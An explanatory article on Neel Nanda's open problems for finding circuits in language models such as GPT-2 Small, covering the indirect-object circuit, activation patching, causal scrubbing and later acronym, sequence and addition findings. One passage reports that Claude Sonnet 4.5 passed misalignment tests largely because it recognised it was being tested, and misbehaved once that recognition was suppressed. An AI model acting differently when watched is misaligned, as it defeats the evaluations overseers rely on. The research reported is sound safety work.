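# "Looking for Circuits in the Wild": Neel Nanda's open problems for real language models

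## What the post asked for and why

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the algorithm it uses to do a task. "Looking for Circuits in the Wild" is a list of 37 open problems in this field. Neel Nanda published it at the turn of 2022–23, mainly for people new to such research. He had previously worked on interpretability at Anthropic and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Many of the problems involve finding out how an ordinary language model does something it is able to do, like completing an acronym or closing a bracket.

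The post is the third in Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence that began on 28 December 2022. The post before it covers toy language models with one to four layers, and the post after it covers small networks trained on algorithmic puzzles such as modular addition. "In the wild" contrasts these with models that were not built to be easy to interpret, such as GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model Nanda uses most in his examples.

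### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its job is to predict the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which starts out as a code for the token and its position. Each layer then adds something to the vector:

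new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Components only ever add to it, so the final vector is a sum with one term per component. Much of the search for circuits relies on calculating how much each term contributed to the answer.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head gives every available position a weight and brings over a weighted average of the information there. It "attends" to the positions with large weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a layer of neurons that processes the information at each position separately. Nanda illustrates how the two kinds of component work together with "ice cream", after which "sundae" is a likely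 word. "Ice rink" and "clotted cream" should not make "sundae" likely, so the model has to combine the fact that the previous token is "ice" with the fact that the current one is "cream". A head can bring the first fact to the current position, but combining it with the second is a non-linear step, which probably needs an MLP layer.

At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This logit difference is the usual measure of how strongly a model favors a right answer over a particular wrong one.

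A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the tokens "A B" have appeared once and "A" appears again. In an early layer, a previous token head has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "B" records that "A" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "A" uses this record to attend to "B", and raises the logit of "B". Anthropic researchers found this pair of heads in two-layer toy models, and found heads with the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

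### Thirty-seven problems in five groups

Nanda took the post's title and pattern from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has 26 attention heads. Almost a third of Nanda's list is follow-up questions about this result.

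| Group | Problems | An example, with its number and rating in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in natural language | 12 | 2.4 (B): completing a three-letter acronym, so that "RFU" follows "Ringmaster Friendship Union (" |
| Circuits in code models | 4 | 2.13 (B): closing brackets, ideally with the right kind of bracket |
| Extensions to the IOI paper | 11 | 2.17 (A): whether five copies of GPT-2 Small, each trained from a different random start, all learn the same circuit |
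| Things that confuse Nanda | 5 | 2.28 (B): why removing the first MLP layer ruins GPT-2 Small |
| Larger models | 5 | 2.35 (C): how models such as GPT-J add two-digit numbers |

The letters rate difficulty, with rough time estimates from Nanda. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks, after some preparation. A beginner could also do a B problem, but it would take at least several weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that someone would first have to turn into a project. Only three problems get a plain A, and all three extend the IOI paper, where a newcomer could start from existing code and results. No problem gets a plain D. The closest is 2.34, rated C to D, on few-shot learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. A star marks the problems that Nanda found exciting,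 but 31 of the 37 have one, so it doesn't help much in choosing.

Two different problems in the post share the number 2.25, so its list of 37 ends at 2.36. A companion spreadsheet by Jay Bailey, meant to help people find collaborators and avoid duplicate work, uses different numbers. In *Circuits in the wild*, an online copy of the spreadsheet's list, the numbers run to 2.38 because a harder version of the problem about email addresses has its own entry and the second 2.25 has its own number. For example, the question about five copies of GPT-2 Small is 2.17 in the post and 2.18 in the online copy.

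### Why anyone should want twenty circuits

Nanda's long-term aim was to reverse engineer frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. At the time he counted "maybe three" well-understood published circuits in language models, and he wanted at least 20.

Part of the case for studying more circuits was that they reveal general principles. The IOI work had already suggested two. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads took over, so the model had redundancy that nobody had designed. The IOI circuit also reuses induction heads to detect that a name has occurred twice. Nanda thought the circuit would have been much harder to decipher if nobody had studied induction heads before. If models reuse parts in this way, every circuit that researchers understand makes the next one easier to understand. A larger collection would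 also provide more evidence about universality, the hypothesis that different models learn the same features and circuits, since researchers can't conclude much from three examples.

Nanda also expected the work to produce better tools, as the IOI project had when it refined activation patching (copying a component's output from one run of the model into another) into more precise methods. The finished circuits would then serve as test cases for interpretability methods that scale easily to large models but reveal less about mechanism. One such method is probing, in which a researcher fits a simple classifier to a model's internal activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. Trying a method on a circuit that is already understood shows what the method detects and what it misses. This is the most durable part of Nanda's case because it doesn't depend on anyone caring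 how GPT-2 Small handles names. It does require the reference circuits to be correct and to resemble the cases in which people will later rely on the method.

Nanda acknowledged that IOI is a cherry-picked task and that GPT-2 Small, with about 100 million parameters, is tiny. GPT-3, which was already two years old, has 175 billion. He said he had still learned a lot from the IOI work, and pointed to the principles and tools just described. He agreed that the field really wants research on less cherry-picked problems, and recommended the easy cases as training. This answers the objection that such work is useless, but leaves open whether the circuits are typical. A researcher who selects tasks that attention heads can plausibly do by moving words around will tend to find circuits made of attention heads, and will learn little about the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.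 Nanda said people were "much more confused" about the MLP layers.

### How to choose a task

The post's advice on picking a problem essentially describes IOI. The task should be close to an algorithm, and IOI can be solved by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The answer should be a single token, as common first names are, so that one prediction captures the whole behaviour. There should also be two natural answers, one right and one wrong. In IOI, "Mary" and "John" are both plausible, so anything that merely makes a name likely raises both logits equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference reflects only the part of the computation that picks the right name.

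The structure should also be common in the training text. Sentences of the Mary-and-John type are common, so a model benefits in training from devoting many parameters to them. Finally, Nanda advised people to find the smallest model that can do the task, and to check whether a toy model will do. GPT-2 Small is the smallest of the GPT-2 family and handles IOI well. Smaller models were also easier to run. By Nanda's rule of thumb in 2022, a free online notebook could run a model of 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, needed several graphics processors or one very expensive one. But the most interesting behaviours fitted this advice worst, because some abilities do not exist in small models at all. On two-digit addition, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got about 15% right and GPT-NeoX about 50%, and smaller models were no use.

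Nanda warned beginners above all against elaborate explanations for simple things. For example, GPT-2 correctly continues "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" with "French", perhaps only because it has learned to link French-sounding names with that word, and not because it has stored facts about the film actress. The way to find out is to vary the prompt many times before examining the model's internals, then form a hypothesis and try to disprove it, starting with quick, unreliable techniques and moving to rigorous ones as confidence grows.

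### What Nanda has said since

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction of the sequence, calling the sequence "fairly out of date" and no longer recommending it as a source of problems to work on. As an example, he said that it does not mention sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, which people can often interpret. In 2022 researchers mostly described circuits in terms of heads and neurons, and sparse autoencoders later offered features as potentially better units.

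That reason for setting the list aside was soon out of date too. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had then cut back that work. They still found the technique good for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, but building a suitable dataset worked better when a researcher already knew what to study.

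By then Nanda had changed his mind about the larger goal. His profile at MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor, dates his growing pessimism about "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model fully, to mid-2024. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that this vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and doubted that any other method could. He did not want the field to shrink, though. He had gone from thinking there was a low chance that interpretability was "an incredibly big deal" to thinking there was a high chance that it was "a medium big deal".

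Nanda, Engels and colleagues list several obstacles to near-complete reverse engineering. Models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders and related methods leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Modern systems work through long chains of sampled text and tool calls, so the algorithm to be recovered is far more complex than the one behind a single next-token prediction. Later components can also compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which is called self-repair, so experiments that remove components no longer give clean results. In 2022 Nanda had presented an example of self-repair, the backup heads in the IOI circuit, as one of the work's best findings, but three years later self-repair was a reason to doubt the programme.

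They propose instead to start from a concrete safety problem and measure progress on a task that stands in for it. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector representing this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without using anything like a circuit. Under this approach, close reconstruction alone no longer counts as progress, but studying a circuit still can if it yields testable predictions, such as which small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour.

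Not everyone has followed. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the older goal on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism can decide between explanations that are hard to tell apart from outside. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most individual neurons are readable after all, in language models as well as image models, and that the field misread its early evidence to the contrary. Nanda called this interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Anthropic's team, however, has moved the same way as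 DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had shifted from its long-term agenda of full understanding to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to supervise by reading their output.

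*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a newer list by 29 people including Nanda, shows how far the field's questions have moved. The 2022 post offers problems suited to a beginner, such as explaining how a model handles acronyms. The newer list covers the field's methods, its applications and its social and political side, and many of its problems concern foundations that the older list took for granted. Sharkey and colleagues hold that attention heads and neurons are not the natural units into which a network divides. The IOI circuit, like most of the circuits that Nanda hoped newcomers would find, is a diagram of attention heads. If they are right, such a diagram can predict what happens when someone removes a head and still divide the network into the wrong parts.

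## How a circuit is found and tested: the indirect object example

Wang and colleagues arrived at the IOI diagram by altering GPT-2 Small's internals and measuring the effect on its answer. They first measured its behaviour from the outside, which is where Nanda advises newcomers to start. They generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

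Despite its high average, the model could not do the task for some names, including Lisa. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) reports these failures from a run on all 9 million sentences that fit one set of the templates. An account of how the model usually finds the right name may not cover these cases.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped the repeated name for the other one. With the Mary and John sentence, the procedure is:

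1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its saved output from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.

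In all three runs the researcher records the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and then calculates how far the copied activation moved the answer back:

fraction recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt, −3.6 on the corrupted prompt and 1.8 after patching one head. The fraction recovered is (1.8 + 3.6) / (3.6 + 3.6) = 0.75, so this head's output carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn shows where that information is.

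The map covers only what differs between the prompts, so the choice of corruption matters. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping the name and the older approach of adding random noise to the name's vector, and found that they picked out different heads. With noise, head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so some heads stop working normally.

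The measure can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because raising a logit by 2 can add anywhere from one to forty percentage points to a probability, depending on the starting value. But the logit difference can make damage to the model look like a partial recovery. On the corrupted prompt, the model assigns a high probability to "John", and a patch that simply damages the model can lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' logits separately.

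A researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose that a later component depends on heads A and B:

| How A and B combine | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
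| Either is enough (OR) | The answer recovers | No effect, because B is still clean |

Someone who tried only one direction could conclude that A does nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that needs another head's output forms an AND with it, and a head with a backup forms an OR with that backup.

### Mean ablation and path patching

To test a set of heads, researchers often remove everything else. Setting the unwanted outputs to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on the average value of those outputs. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over other sentences. They chose sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it was or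 that one name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the repetition, since they all repeat a name.

Changing one head alters everything after it, so neither ablation nor ordinary patching shows how a head exerts its influence. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time, they detected at most one of the three name movers. Path patching isolates a single connection. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its value from a sentence with three random names, held every other head at its value from the original sentence, and let the MLP layers respond. Any change in the answer then came from that head without passing through another one. The same method can measure one head's effect on another. The researcher computes the input the second head would get if only the first had changed, then reruns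 the model with only that input altered.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the last word of the prompt and looked for heads that affect the output directly. Replacing the direct contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, sharply reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, the team fed them the vectors of many names and applied each head's output weights. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

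The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head chooses where to attend by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key from each available position. It then brings over a third vector, the value, from the positions that match. Path patching into the name movers' queries pointed to heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Without the contribution of these heads, the name movers attend more to the first "John".

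The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but their output contains information about where the first one is, so earlier heads must have moved that information to the second "John". The team found four such heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, using information that previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 put there. Wang and colleagues did not work out how later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has occurred before.

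| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
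| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

That makes 26 heads in seven classes. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name is there. To separate them, the team replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Random new names in the same order left the position signal intact but made the token signal irrelevant, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names did the reverse. The token signal was still right, but the position signal pointed to "Mary", and the logit difference fell to −0.99, so that the model now preferred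 "John". A simple sum fitted all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it is right and −1 when it is reversed, and the token signal counts as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The heads pass along something like a pointer, which seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding text at the start of the sentence made no difference.

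### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then asked how well the 26 heads account for the behaviour. F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's when all other heads are mean-ablated.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit scored about 3.10 and the model 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. But this test is too easy to pass. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, scored within 0.1 of the whole model. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful and still omit the other.

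Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Remove any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and the two should still perform alike. The incompleteness score is the gap between them:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The gap was small when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class, though the 13-head circuit failed these checks. But a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal logit difference. It found similarly large gaps for the 13-head circuit.

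The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but removing the least important ones changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The failure on completeness shows that the circuit can stop behaving like the model when both are damaged in the same way. It does not show that the name movers or S-inhibition heads are mislabelled, since separate evidence supports those labels. The heads in the worst sets came from several classes and formed no recognisable group, so the failure did not identify one missing part. The diagram alone is not a reliable way to predict the effect of an arbitrary intervention.

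Even the 87% needs some qualification, because the test left all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task when all but the first are removed. The figure is also an average over many sentences, and research listed by MATS found that the IOI circuit does not behave like the full model even on some ordinary inputs from the original task.

### Causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways of using patching, which match Nanda's advice to move from quick techniques to rigorous ones. For exploration, they recommend patching large pieces first, with prompts that differ only slightly, and leaving path patching until last. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts and corrupting everything outside the circuit at once.

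Causal scrubbing is a stricter way to confirm a hypothesis about a circuit. Such a hypothesis implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given component. For example, a previous token head should produce an equally useful output on any text with the same previous token. The method swaps in activations from these inputs throughout the network, and uses random inputs for components the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

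Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model. The textbook account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance. Revising the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with some other changes, raised the figure to 86%. So the method can help improve a hypothesis as well as reject it.

The IOI circuit did worse under causal scrubbing. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, found that it recovered 50% of the logit difference. A more specific version of the hypothesis, which also limited where the circuit's heads got their inputs, recovered 22%. In both cases, results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviation exceeded the average. Variengien gave two reasons why these figures were lower than the 87% faithfulness score. Replacing activations with ones from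 random sentences does more damage than replacing them with averages, and causal scrubbing tests particular paths instead of whole heads. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to put the paper's claims in serious doubt. That seems fair, since the circuit is a good short description of the main route, though many smaller routes also matter.

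Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability. He thought other researchers had little incentive to use a method that makes their explanations look bad.

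### Automated search and new units

Researchers have since automated much of the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy of the IOI team and others introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output and tries removing one connection at a time. If the model's output barely changes, the connection stays out. This is slow, because even GPT-2 Small has a great many connections. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

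estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the input to the receiving component changes. Calculating the estimate takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. But the estimate assumes this rate is constant, so it can miss a connection whose effect is flat at first and then steep. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

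These methods speed up the search, but the results are still diagrams of heads and layers. Other researchers have built circuits from features like those of sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Anthropic researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with a network of such features, trained to give the same outputs. They drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature contributed to others and to the answer on a given prompt. The method worked on production models for many kinds of behaviour. However, the graphs did not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and the researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

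Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions. Their team at OpenAI instead trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many parts. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. A circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only nine connections.

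One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head responds when the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Successfully predicting new behaviour from a mechanism is stronger evidence than a high recovery score.

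These models are not "in the wild" in Nanda's sense, because their makers trained them to be interpretable. They also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. To help interpret existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with bridges that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and used a bridge to carry the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

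### AI agents and the published answer

Once a search has found the components, someone still has to work out what each one does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They told it which components belonged to each of six published circuits, including 18 heads of the IOI circuit. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts to test its ideas, and it used about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones but rarely matched them completely. The model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response.

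The agreement may overstate what the agent discovered. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the IOI circuit, it listed the name movers and S-inhibition heads by number. It made some mistakes, such as including head 1.4, which is not in the circuit. During the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, though one of the one-pass explanations used the term "name mover".

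To test whether Claude was relying on memory, they mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was not just reciting the paper. At lower proportions accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible. Claude therefore used the evidence, but the test doesn't show whether it would have found the same roles without having read about them.

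Agreement with a published circuit is also a doubtful standard, because the published labels can be wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small model, a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They propose a test that doesn't need a published answer, which is to swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and see whether the model's output stays the same. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28.

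## What has been found for the language, code and larger-model problems

Researchers have since published detailed circuits for two of Nanda's natural-language problems, acronyms and common sequences, though the main papers on them do not cite his post. They have also learned a good deal about what models represent when doing addition, factual recall and few-shot learning, which he rated harder, but much less about how the MLP layers compute those representations. A few of the smaller problems seem to have received no attention.

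### Three-letter acronyms

Problem 2.4 is to work out how GPT-2 Small gets from "Ringmaster Friendship Union (" to "RFU". García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, traced this ability to eight attention heads. They built 800 prompts from random nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", so that the model could not have memorised the answers. They also chose words whose initials are separate tokens. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than the best wrong letter's, which makes the right letter roughly nine times as likely.

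They then corrupted the prompts in three ways and patched the results into the original run. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the corruptions were:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | What patching showed |
|---|---|---|
| Current word | "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK" | Heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 move the initial "L" to the end of the prompt |
| Previous words | "The Ego Icy Lender (CK" | A weaker effect, spread over many heads, including previous token heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 |
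| Previous letters | "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ" | A stronger effect, because the model uses the letters so far to find the next word |

García-Carrasco and colleagues call heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 "letter mover heads". These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the next word's initial and raise the logit of that letter. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "L" with a space before it is a different token from "L" without one, so the heads also have to convert the first into the second. The weights alone confirm that they do, since the four heads' combined output for a capital letter with a space favours the same letter without one, though the pattern is faint for 8.11 on its own.

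To predict the first letter, the heads need information about word order, because no earlier letter shows which word comes next. This information seems to come from other heads' attention rather than from the position code in each token's vector. Swapping the codes of the first and third initials barely changed where the letter movers attended. Heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, and this weight generally falls as the text goes on, so it gives a rough measure of position. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these weights as well as the codes, the average prediction for the first letter changed to the third word's initial, and the weights caused most of the change.

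Finally, García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit. With every head ablated, the model preferred wrong letters. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight heads in the circuit did slightly better than the whole model. This tests faithfulness, but they do not report testing completeness, so other heads may be able to do the same work.

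*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) offers some independent support. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a program on variants of IOI and two other tasks to remove unneeded connections from GPT-2 Small. Without further training, the program kept seven of the eight acronym heads. However, its circuit had 491 connections, which could involve a large share of the model's heads, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds.

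Five of the eight heads also belong to the IOI circuit. For example, head 9.9 copies names in the IOI circuit and letters in this one, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads in both. Nanda hoped to see this kind of overlap when he argued that each circuit would make the next one easier to understand.

### Numbers, days and months

Problem 2.2 is about continuing common sequences, such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for heads that GPT-2 Small uses for numerals, number words and months alike. They placed the sequences in sentences, so that one person was born in February, the next in March, and so on. Their measure was the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last one in the prompt. Three heads stood out, and removing any of them from the circuit lowered performance on all three tasks:

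| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | −33% | −34% | −73% | Links neighbouring members of a sequence that is in order |
| 7.11 | −42% | −45% | −45% | Brings this information to the end of the prompt, favouring recent members |
| 9.1 | −35% | −28% | −43% | Attends to the last member and raises the logit of the next |

Head 0.1, which detects repeated names in the IOI circuit, mattered for all three tasks as well.

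Lan and colleagues think the MLP layer just after head 9.1 is mainly responsible for finding the next member of the sequence. Removing it cut performance by more than 90%, and for most prompts the right answer ranked first only after this layer. But another explanation fits these results. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and concluded that head 9.1 steps from one day to the next, while the MLP layer lowers the score of the current day. Lan and colleagues' measure subtracts the score of the current member, so removing a layer that lowers that score would also look like a loss of the ability to continue the sequence.

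Head 9.1 is a successor head, which is a common type. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave heads a token such as "Monday" and checked whether their output favoured "Tuesday" over every other day. They call a head a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This is good evidence for universality, though it concerns single heads rather than whole circuits.

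To find out how one successor head can handle so many sequences, Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP layer, which the head reads, into features. The most important features tended to encode a token's place in its sequence modulo 10 (the remainder after division by 10). "2", "32" and "February" share a feature because their places, 2, 32 and 2, all leave a remainder of 2. This feature makes the head favour tokens with a remainder of 3. A separate part of the MLP output identifies the kind of sequence, so "February" leads to "March" and not to "3".

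Editing the features changed the head's output, but not always as expected. When Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Edits that increased the remainder worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered it mostly failed because the head is biased towards later members of a sequence. The mod-10 features do not explain this bias. The edits did not work at all for days or letters.

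Problem 2.3 is more complicated because the numbers in a list may have any amount of text between them. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads are necessary for continuing numbered lists, which explains how a model gets from "2" to "3" but not how it finds the "2" again after a long paragraph. Lan and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the spacing in their prompts regular. The Pythia successor head also completes acronyms in ordinary text, so its name describes only part of what it does.

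### Two-digit addition

For problem 2.35, Nanda suggested looking for directions in the residual stream that represent the sum of *a* and *b* as waves:

cos((a + b + x)ω) and sin((a + b + x)ω), where ω = 2πk/100

Here *x* is a possible carry, and the whole number *k* sets how often the wave repeats. With *k* = 10 it repeats every 10 numbers, so it records the last digit. Nanda had found waves like these in a small network trained on modular addition.

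In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J, one of the two models Nanda had named. The model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position, where MLP layers combine them into a helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not work out exactly how the neurons do this.

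Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had given a different account in 2024. They found that Llama-3-8B and several other models rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit. The combined effect of these neurons, rather than any single one, favours the right answer.

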